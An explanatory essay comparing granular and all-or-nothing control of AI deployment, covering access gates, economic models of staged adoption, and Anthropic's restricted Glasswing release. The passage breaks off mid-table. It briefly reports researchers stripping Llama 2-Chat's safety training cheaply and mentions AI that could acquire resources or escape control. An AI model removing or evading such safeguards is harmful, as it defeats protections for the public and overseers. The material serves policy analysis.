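# Granular and all-or-nothing control of AI deployment: what each costs and what each prevents

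## What granular control means and how to judge it

Governments and AI developers can control how people use an AI system in two broad ways. Binary control allows or forbids the system as a whole, as when a country blocks a chatbot or a company decides not to release a model. Granular control allows some capabilities, uses, users, stages of release or degrees of independence and restricts others. A developer uses granular control when its chatbot explains chemistry to anyone but refuses to give a recipe for nerve gas. A hospital also uses it when it lets the same chatbot summarise patients' notes but not prescribe drugs.

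The choice matters because frontier models, those among the most capable AI models of their time, are general-purpose. The same model can write marketing copy, fix software and answer questions about viruses. Banning it to stop one dangerous use also removes all its other uses. Granular control keeps more of the benefit, but someone has to distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones, and people who want the dangerous uses will try to get around the restrictions.

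Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that most of the debate about releasing AI models considers only two options. Either the developer keeps the model on its own servers, or it publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They think this confuses the question of how capable a system may become with the question of who may obtain a given capability, and on what terms.

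### Five things a gate can attach to

A gate is any check that a person or a system must pass before getting a capability, a use or a level of access. The most direct kind removes or blocks a capability for everyone. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator: OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of its training data. A developer can also leave the ability in the model and add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use capability thresholds to decide when such measures are due. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability that requires stated safeguards once a model reaches it.

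A gate on use restricts what people do with an AI ability, or the domain where they use it, without changing the ability itself. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, gives the example of a platform that forbids customers to make political advertisements with its AI tools but does not restrict other political speech.

Developers can also sort users into access tiers, each a group that gets the same set of capabilities, usually after vetting. A company might give working attack code to security researchers whose identity it has checked and refuse it to everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes roughly this for dual-use cyber abilities, which are useful to both attackers and defenders. A classifier would detect sensitive requests, and only authorised users would get an answer, with finer tiers based on how likely misuse is and how much damage it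 would do.

The autonomy level is how far a system may act without a person approving or reviewing its actions. An email assistant that drafts replies but cannot send them has a low level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It takes one example agent and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and sketches five versions with the same capability but different degrees of user involvement. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction for organisations that deploy agents. A rating of what an agent can do informs the decision about how much it may do alone, but does not settle it. Toh and Jain link both capability and autonomy to access. Their autonomy scale runs from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or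 change their own deployment, and a high rating favours stricter access even for a system with moderate capability.

The remaining object of control is the stage of release. In a staged release, a developer first gives a system to a small group, say a few hundred testers for a month, and widens access as evidence comes in. This partly answers an objection to one-off testing, raised in a Fortune commentary (2026), that nobody can certify in advance what a system will do with a tool that does not exist yet. Staging works only while the developer can still withdraw the system. Toh and Jain point out that a developer who hosts a model can monitor it, slow it, patch it or cut people off, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

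Most real controls combine several gates, and the combination can matter more than the strictness of any one gate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares three options. Limiting the whole model to a small group also withholds its harmless abilities from everyone else. Erasing the dual-use abilities could make the model useless to legitimate researchers. The third option is to give the model to many people and check permission only when someone asks for the sensitive ability, which combines a capability gate with a user gate.

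### Harm, mistakes and leaks

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the harms in question. A 1% chance of damage worth 4,000 is an expected harm of 40. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts might estimate expected harm for AI by mapping capability tests, incident reports and uplift studies (which measure how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it) onto the pathways by which an attacker causes damage. This analysis can favour narrow control if it shows that one capability opens up a whole pathway, because a developer can then concentrate on that capability. It can also favour broader control, because two abilities that look tolerable separately may be dangerous in combination, and restricting either one based on its risk alone may overlook that danger.

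The most important input for comparing a ban with a gate, the estimate of risk, is still a rough guess. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, and in seven of them the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated total risk. However, the paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet.

A false positive is a harmless request that a gate blocks by mistake. DALL-E 2 once blocked a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a crude filter might reject the words "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Even a fairly good filter produces many false positives when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly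 flags 5% of the rest. It would block 90 dangerous requests and 4,995 harmless ones out of every 100,000.

Better filters reduce false positives, but they help less when a dangerous ability is hard to separate from harmless ones. A dangerous ability is separable if a gate can restrict it without also restricting similar harmless ones. Curl and Rozenshtein think cleanly separable abilities are rare. The skill that produces phishing emails, which trick people into giving up secrets, also produces ordinary marketing copy, and a detailed discussion of virology could help someone making a weapon or someone making a vaccine. When both people need the same answer, a gate can't tell them apart by checking the answer, so it has to use information about who is asking or what they do next.

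Whether a harmful ability can be separated from a useful one can depend on where the control is applied. MegaSyn was a drug-discovery program that steered away from molecules it predicted to be toxic. In 2021, as Anderljung and Hazell recount, two researchers reversed that setting, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Removing the program's ability to predict toxicity would have made it unfit for designing safe drugs. Anderljung and Hazell propose controlling the output instead, by hosting such programs on a server, blocking compounds above a toxicity limit, and letting researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exception. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about rules in general. They argue that rules close to the source, on chips or training data, are blunt, while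 rules close to the use are more precise but require someone to monitor the uses, which is hard at scale.

Displacement is harm that a gate blocks in one place but that then happens through another route or system. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new providers can enter a market easily, rules that bind only the established ones may shift activity to less scrupulous competitors. The best evidence on how much harm moves comes from ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Displacement was the exception, and when it occurred it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. This is a good reason not to assume that blocked harm always reappears elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to how much would reappear with AI, because a person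 refused by one chatbot can paste the same request into another within seconds, while a burglar has to find another street. The amount largely depends on whether a comparable system without the gate exists.

Displacement also gives developers a bad argument for releasing a dangerous ability, which is that the release adds little if the ability is already available elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with existing models as one useful measure but warns against relying on it, because each release then becomes the baseline used to justify the next. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

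### The ratio and the net benefit

One way to combine these is to divide the reduction in expected harm from a control by the benefit the control takes away. If the ratio is above 1, the control is better than no control.

The closest published relative is Anderljung and Hazell's "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", which covers deliberate misuse only. They split it into two factors, and the same split works for harm of every kind:

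harm avoided ÷ benefit lost = (total harm ÷ total benefit) × (share of harm removed ÷ share of benefit removed)

They call the first factor the Value Ratio and the second the Targetedness Ratio. Their prose defines targetedness as the inverse of the ratio in their formula, which is the version used here. A fully effective ban removes all of the harm and all of the benefit, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. Granular control has a better ratio than such a ban whenever it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

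A control with a better ratio is not necessarily the better policy. *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the since-rescinded guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to US agencies on weighing regulations, warned that ratios do not reveal which option yields the greatest net benefit, meaning the benefit that remains minus the harm that remains. A control can be so small that it sacrifices almost no benefit and scores well, yet fails to prevent a disaster.

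In this invented example, an AI system has three uses. Use A has a benefit of 60 and an expected harm of 2, use B has 30 and 8, and use C has 10 and 40. The imperfect gate in the table stops 90% of C and wrongly blocks 5% of A and B. In the right-hand columns, C's expected harm is 400 instead of 40, and the other inputs are the same.

| Rule | Net benefit, C's harm 40 | Ratio, C's harm 40 | Net benefit, C's harm 400 | Ratio, C's harm 400 |
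|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50 | – | −310 | – |
| Ban | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Perfect gate on C | 80 | 4 | 80 | 40 |
| Imperfect gate on C | 73 | 2.7 | 37 | 26.7 |
| Imperfect gate, 60% of the harm blocked in C displaced | 51.4 | 1.1 | −179 | 10.7 |

If C's harm is 40, unrestricted use brings 100 of benefit and 50 of harm, a net of 50. A ban gives up all 100 of benefit to avoid the 50 of harm. A perfect gate gives up only C's benefit of 10 and avoids 40 of harm, so it nets 80. Moving from the gate to a ban would give up another 90 of benefit to avoid the last 10 of harm.

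The imperfect gate reduces benefit by 9 in C and by 4.5 in A and B combined, for a total of 13.5. It reduces harm by 36 in C and by 0.5 in A and B combined, for a total of 36.5. The net is 73, and the ratio of harm avoided to benefit lost is about 2.7. Two-thirds of the lost benefit comes from people with good reasons to use C, whom the gate blocks because of poor separability. A more accurate filter on A and B would recover only some or all of the other third.

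If 60% of the harm blocked in C happens through some other system instead, that adds back 21.6 of harm and the gate's net benefit falls to 51.4, barely better than having no gate. The ratio falls to about 1.1, or to 1.04 if an analyst counts the displaced harm as a cost of the gate instead of subtracting it from the harm avoided. The net benefit is 51.4 either way. OMB gave this kind of sensitivity to bookkeeping as another reason to distrust ratios.

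The order changes when C's harm is 400. The imperfect gate still nets 37 without displacement, but with displacement it nets minus 179, which is worse than the ban's net of zero. The ratios rank these two in the wrong order, with the gate at 10.7 under displacement and the ban at 4.1. A token control that blocks one in a hundred instances of C, with no mistakes or displacement, has a ratio of 40, the same as the perfect gate, but leaves the net at about minus 306.

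The choice between the imperfect gate and the ban depends on both severity and displacement. Without displacement, the gate is better until C's expected harm reaches 770. With 60% displaced, that limit drops to about 120. Neither number means much on its own, and two sides debating how dangerous an ability is won't reach agreement if they make different assumptions about where else people can get it.

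The ban's zero also rests on the generous assumption that the ban holds everywhere. If 60% of C's harm escaped the ban too, the result would be minus 240, worse than the leaking gate, because the ban would also give up A and B. The break-even point is about 45%. A ban on one company's product, with close substitutes on sale, may well be past it. The example also leaves out what people learn from limited use, which economists study in models of step-by-step adoption.

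### Uses, models, companies or a halt

The policy dispute is partly about these quantities, though the participants seldom put it that way. One group wants the law to regulate how people use AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes people who hurt others with hammers but does not dictate how manufacturers make them. A commentary in Tech Policy Press proposes HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, as a model because it protects patients' data whatever technology a hospital uses. Regulating use works best when the authorities can find the offender and a court can repair the damage. Curl and Rozenshtein note that many AI harms involve foreign or anonymous actors, and that prevention is worth more when the harm is irreversible.

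Others would regulate the models, or the companies that build them. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think such a threshold becomes outdated. OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below it, although this small model could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also object to rules on uses, which can burden every business that adopts AI and so discourage adoption. They would have the law cover large developers, identified for instance by their yearly spending on AI research, and consider each developer's activities as a whole. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, distrusts oversight of whole systems and would regulate particular capabilities and the conditions of access to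 them, perhaps with identity checks for the most sensitive. He worries that broad oversight also slows the spread of defensive AI, a lost benefit that is easy to overlook.

A third position is to slow or stop development itself. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies to slow work on frontier AI, and OpenAI and xAI backed him, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported. In the terms of the example, supporters of a halt in effect put C's harm very high and doubt that any gate would catch enough of it. Lorica, who prefers existing laws for each sector, is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.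 In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether a law against AI that improves itself would also forbid an engineer to use a coding agent on a training pipeline.

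## Two economic models of adopting a risky technology in steps

In the invented example with uses A, B and C, everyone knew each use's expected harm from the start. Real regulators learn how dangerous a technology is partly by watching it in use. Starting small is more useful when regulators can learn from one step before taking the next, and when mistakes are irreversible.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when each sector of an economy should switch to a new technology that may prove harmful. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator should do about a single AI system whose developer is more optimistic than everyone else. Both models are built around learning and irreversibility, and both give reasons for moving in steps, but they rest on assumptions that other economists dispute.

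### The damage threshold

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors. From then on, each sector that still uses it suffers damage every year, some far more than others. Sectors that can go back to the old technology do so, but some can't. Schools, for example, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

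Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at random, with the same chance each year. Every quiet year is therefore mild evidence that there won't be one, and the estimated probability falls. Acemoglu and Lensman ask what a planner who cares about the whole society would do, and the answer is a damage threshold L. A sector should adopt the new technology once L rises above the sector's own potential damage:

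L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q)) ÷ (μλη) − e^(−q) ÷ (ρ − gO)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| δ | A sector's yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 to 5, spread evenly over sectors |
| α | A sector's output per unit of the new technology's quality | 1 |
| ρ | Discount rate, at which future output loses value | 4% a year |
| gN, gO | Growth rates of the new and old technologies | 2.6% and 2% a year |
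| q | Natural logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's | 0 at first, then up 0.006 a year |
| μ | Current probability that a disaster will ever come | 20% at first |
| λ | Yearly arrival rate of a disaster, if one is coming | 5%, or 20 years on average |
| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology is stuck with it after a disaster | 50% |

The product μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps a given sector, about 0.5% at the start. The term α − e^(−q) is the sector's gain from using the new technology this year, and the last term accounts for the old technology's output, which a trapped sector loses permanently.

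The formula, like the ratio of harm avoided to benefit lost, compares the gain a sector gives up by waiting another year with the risk of getting trapped that it avoids. If a sector's output under the new technology is 1, waiting in year 20 gives up 0.11, because the new technology is then 13% better than the old one. For a sector with δ = 3, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.39, about 3.5 times as much, so the sector should wait. For the safest sectors, where δ = 1, waiting avoids only 0.09, so they should adopt. By year 40, waiting would give up 0.21 in the δ = 3 sector and avoid only 0.15, so that sector should already have switched.

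L determines the share of all sectors that should have adopted the new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman also try a new technology that grows faster, at 3.8% a year.

| Year | Probability of a disaster, if none has happened | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |

This is very slow compared with the adoption of ChatGPT, which had 100 million users two months after its launch. But the inputs are rough. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk, so as to include lesser disasters too. The growth rates come from a consultancy's forecast of what automation might add to the US economy.

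The share at year 20 depends heavily on η. It rises from 3% to 78% if one adopting sector in ten gets stuck instead of one in two. If no sector ever gets stuck, every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology is better than the old one, because sectors can always switch back.

The timetable also depends on how much better the new technology is at the start. The calibration gives it no advantage in year 0, so little is lost by waiting in the early years. With a 20% advantage at the start, the safest sectors should adopt in about year 3 instead of year 18, and 30% of sectors should have adopted by year 20. If AI is already much better than what it replaces, the model therefore favors adopting it earlier than the timetable suggests. In all these variants, the least dangerous sectors still adopt first.

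### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

A more promising technology should start being adopted earlier but take longer to reach every sector. The technology that grows 3.8% a year overtakes the old one sooner than the slower-growing technology does, and the safest sectors should adopt it in about year 9. From about year 22, however, it should be in fewer sectors than the slower-growing technology, and full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40.

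This is because damage grows with the technology's capability. A trapped sector suffers a yearly loss that grows at the rate gN. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows 3.8% a year. Waiting a few years gives up relatively little, because most of the value of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future and will still be available after the wait. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

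This result depends on damage being proportional to capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume a fixed amount of damage per sector, in the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the published paper, faster growth speeds up adoption. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The abstract of the 2024 published version accordingly limits the claim to damages that are "large and proportional to the new technology's productivity".

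Proportional damage seems about right for cyberattacks, since a system that finds more software flaws can do more harm with them. It seems less right for cheating at school, because a chatbot that can write a passable essay already does most of the damage that a better one would.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally likely however many sectors have adopted the technology, so slower adoption only reduces the number of sectors exposed when a disaster happens. If wider use makes a disaster more likely, the case for caution is stronger than the formula implies.

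### Taxes, and holding back the most dangerous sectors

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which may be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. The standard remedy in economics is a tax equal to the harm a firm ignores. Here, firms would pay a yearly tax on using the new technology, equal to the chance that a disaster strikes that year and leaves the sector unable to stop using the technology, multiplied by the present value of the damage to other people.

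A separate tax of this kind for each sector leads firms to adopt exactly when the planner would want them to. The tax eventually shrinks to zero if and only if λ is greater than gN, so that years without a disaster lower the perceived risk faster than the potential damage grows. To set the tax, the government would have to know each sector's private and social damages, and nobody has these figures for AI.

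A uniform tax requires less information, but it can only delay adoption and can't change the order in which firms adopt. It reaches the optimum only if private and social damages rank the sectors alike, so that the sectors most dangerous to society are also the ones where firms themselves have most to lose. If the ranking is reversed, the most dangerous sectors adopt first at any tax rate. Acemoglu and Lensman show in the *Online Appendix* that the best uniform tax then prevents every sector from adopting until a certain date and allows them all to adopt afterwards. The government ends up with this binary control because the tax is the same for every sector, even though the planner would like to treat them differently.

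Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a rule they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the new technology could cause more than a chosen level of social damage may not use it until a chosen date, and the other sectors decide for themselves. They prove that if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage, some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. The proof doesn't show which rule is better, and a government that picks the wrong sectors or holds them back too long could do more harm than if it hadn't regulated. Still, ranking power grids as riskier than advertising is much easier than putting a price on the risk in either. Combining the rule with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone, because the tax also slows firms that are free to choose.

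All these instruments act on whole sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out how people use the technology within a sector, and they note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse. A hospital that can block prescribing while allowing other uses doesn't have to choose between adopting the technology and waiting. The model compares a ban with a delay, so it is of little help in assessing the narrower controls that AI developers use.

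### When developers privately think the risk is small

Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer with one AI system over two periods. In the first, the developer can release the system to everyone or run a beta test with a limited group. The test may produce information about the system's harms, and more testers make this more likely. In the second period, the developer releases the system or withdraws it. Some of the harm falls on people who don't use the system, such as when AI-generated content polarises an election.

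The developer expects this harm to be smaller than the rest of society does, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. The disagreement doesn't come from either side lying or from the developer having secret evidence.

Suppose a developer could earn 6 from releasing a system. Society expects the release to cause 10 in harm to others, while the developer expects 2. The regulator announces that the developer must pay for any harm that occurs. The developer expects to pay 2 and keep 4, so it releases the system even though society expects a net loss. The rule would work perfectly if both expected the same harm.

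The regulator could instead charge 10 in advance, based on its own estimate. That stops this release, but it doesn't lead the developer to choose the right size for a beta test. An optimistic developer thinks the test will probably go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it wants to test on too many people. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on the developer's true beliefs. If the regulator asked about them, the developer would gain by pretending to be more worried than it is, since a pessimistic developer pays less. A flat tax per user can be set correctly only for the average developer.

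Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the number of users directly. If the regulator expects more benefit than harm, it allows full release. Otherwise, it allows a test of limited size, then uses the results to approve the system for everyone or order its withdrawal. This policy reaches the social optimum even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so wants at least as many testers as the regulator allows, which means the limit determines how many there are.

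The best test size depends on how quickly information comes in. Suppose there are a million potential users, 100,000 testers would be certain to reveal the harm, and the chance of revealing it rises with the square root of the number of testers. If the expected later gain per person is 4% of the expected net loss per tester, the best test has 4,000 people and a 20% chance of revealing the harm. If the expected gain doubles, the best test has 16,000 people and a 40% chance.

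If a test produces no information, the regulator still expects more harm than benefit, so the system stays off the market. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. The difference matters in practice because a developer will want to count a pilot without incidents as evidence of safety, and it is evidence only if the pilot could have revealed the harm.

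Irreversibility is the main reason to go slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but it removes the reason for steps in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. If nobody can withdraw a system after the first period, the best policy in the second model is to allow the release when expected benefits exceed expected harms and forbid it otherwise. Publishing an open-weight model is a yes-or-no decision of this kind. The models differ because Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns while a sector waits, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator learns only from a test, which is useless if it's too late to act on the result.

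Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the kind of testing in their model. Their case for limits over taxes applies only to taxes that rise in proportion to the number of users. A tax that confiscated all revenue from users beyond the permitted number would work equally well, but it would in effect be a limit. The social optimum is optimal according to society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares. If the developer's optimism turns out to be justified, the rule will have held back a good product.

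### Learning by waiting or learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, criticizes the assumption that society learns about harm just by waiting. He calls this "lab learning" because it means finding the harm without putting the technology on the market. In his model, people find out about harm only by using AI, and the chance of noticing it is proportional to how widely they use it.

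This example uses invented inputs. Full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, it also does damage of 4 in each period. Benefits and damage in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
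|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |

If AI has a 28% chance of being harmful, the expected damage is 1.12, more than the benefit, so a planner who couldn't learn would refuse to adopt it. If the planner can learn by use and then withdraw, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.12 in the first period but reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. There is a 72% chance that it's harmless, in which case the second period is worth 0.9. The expected total is about +0.53. A pause would avoid the small first-period loss, but the planner wouldn't learn whether AI is harmful.

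If adoption is irreversible, it is best to start with partial adoption. The pessimistic planner starts with 42% instead of nothing, to learn, and the optimistic planner starts with 69% instead of everything, to avoid being stuck with full adoption. If planners could learn in the lab, they would not need to adopt early to gain information. The same harms and benefits can therefore justify a delay, a partial start or a full release, depending on where the information comes from and whether anyone can act on it.

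Gans thinks lab learning works when conditions in the lab resemble those outside, as with drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it. By the same logic, it makes little sense to release a model openly to find out whether it can help someone build a biological weapon, because experts can test for that beforehand and the harm would be irreversible. It is much harder to find out in a lab how chatbots affect students' motivation, though schools that adopt them may also find it hard to stop using them.

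Even when learning requires use, a little use may be enough. Gans's planner goes straight to full adoption in the reversible case partly because, in that model, half as many users give half the chance of noticing the harm. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the first testers provide the most information, which favours a small test. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. A few thousand testers will notice if a chatbot often gives bad medical advice, but they will probably miss a harm that affects one user in a million. For such rare harms, the chance of detection grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, as in Gans's model.

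Gans is also more favourable to liability. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing technologies whose harms come to light through use, and finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Prohibiting a technology or research on it can be costly, whereas liability makes firms consider the possible harm but still lets them go ahead if the benefits are larger. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability works well when developers know the risks better than regulators do and there is little disagreement. It works badly when optimistic developers don't expect to pay, and for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

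### Limits that move, and competition between countries

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that the regulator knows even less. The developer learns privately as it develops the technology, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns.

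The regulator's best policy is to charge an up-front fee and set a hard limit on development, with no further tax below the limit. Taxing each step could make the developer stop when continuing would have been better for everyone. Without that tax, the developer stops early only if it becomes pessimistic, and the more cautious regulator would then want it to stop too.

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. When a technology's harms are rare and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic, each step without an accident makes the developer slightly more confident. At every step it is just confident enough to continue, while a regulator with the same information would have stopped. Under a tax that rises linearly with development, the resulting losses can be unbounded. A tax that rises steeply enough also protects the regulator, because it eventually works like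 a limit.

A fixed limit will sometimes stop a developer with excellent evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this because the regulator can't tell such a developer from a weakly optimistic one. If the regulator also learns, the limit should change only when the regulator's own beliefs do, not just because the developer has become more confident. Without the expertise to run or read safety tests, a regulator has no basis for loosening its limit, and good technologies will stay restricted longer than they should.

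These models have one regulator and no foreign rivals. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a 2026 paper by Lian and Schaab, *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition*, which studies how countries' decisions affect one another's incentives to regulate. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, a country that waits while others adopt gives up as much output as it would without rivals. If the damage crosses borders, waiting prevents less harm, so the country gives up more output for each unit of harm it avoids. Each country therefore has a reason to wait less than it would if all of them decided together.

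But a country that waits can also learn from the others' mistakes. Gans points out that this tends to produce too little learning, since the country that tries something first bears the risk and everyone shares the information. So competition can push a country to adopt too early to gain output or too late to gain information, and the models don't determine which effect is larger.

### Jones's single switch

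Acemoglu and Lensman contrast their work with *The AI Dilemma*, a paper by the economist Charles Jones published in 2024. Jones models the economy as one sector in which AI raises growth and carries a small probability of human extinction. The only choice is whether to run AI and for how long.

The answer depends heavily on how much people value additional wealth when they are already rich. If its value falls off quickly, or if there is a ceiling on how good life can get, further growth soon stops being worth a chance of losing everything. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner values every unit of output equally, so it has no such aversion to risk. It is cautious only because some sectors can't switch back.

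Jones's model has only one sector, so no safer sectors could adopt the technology first. Whether this is a gap in the model or an accurate description depends on the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman add up damage sector by sector, so if 3% of sectors use the technology, at most 3% can get trapped. That is reasonable for AI that ruins education or floods social media with lies, but not for a system that could cause a pandemic or escape human control from any one place that uses it. Keeping such a system out of the other 97% of sectors would do little to protect them.

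## Project Glasswing: giving Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. In February it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, and it recommended staged release to other developers. The result is hard to interpret, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The delay also gave less protection than it seemed to, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

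Anthropic had more concrete evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find security flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI could now beat all but the most skilled humans at both. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.

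Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so removing them would probably have made it worse at ordinary tasks too. Filtering requests was also difficult, since attackers and defenders both begin by asking where the flaws are. Anthropic did not yet have a filter it trusted and planned to refine one on a less dangerous model. In the meantime, it restricted who could use Mythos Preview.

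### The terms of the head start

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

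Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some might not take precautions. If defenders repaired enough flaws before then, attackers with an equally good model would find fewer left. All-or-nothing control doesn't offer this advantage. A general release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model on the same day, while withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws for the next company's model to find. Glasswing's first stage was supposed to make the technology less harmful, whereas the first stage in economic models of step-by-step adoption is useful because it reveals how harmful a technology is.

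The restriction also kept everyone outside the project from using the model for harmless work, at least until Anthropic released a filtered successor, Claude Fable 5, in June.

OpenAI withheld less than Anthropic did. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer guardrails through a programme called Trusted Access, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It also helped US agencies, state and local governments and foreign allies sign up. The public release let programmers with no interest in security use GPT-5.5 for ordinary work, but OpenAI had to rely on its guardrails to prevent misuse by the public, a risk Anthropic wasn't yet willing to take. In June, OpenAI also announced Project Daybreak, an effort with partners to patch software.

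Anthropic later moved towards OpenAI's design. In October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three access tiers, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Security professionals apply for the tier that suits their work and get models with fewer blocking filters.

### Flaws found, reported and fixed

An update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. The comparison doesn't show how much effort Mozilla put into each search, but it is the clearest public case of the head start working as intended.

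Other evidence suggests that defenders could have done a lot without Mythos Preview. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures without releasing the details.

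Most of the detailed figures cover open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
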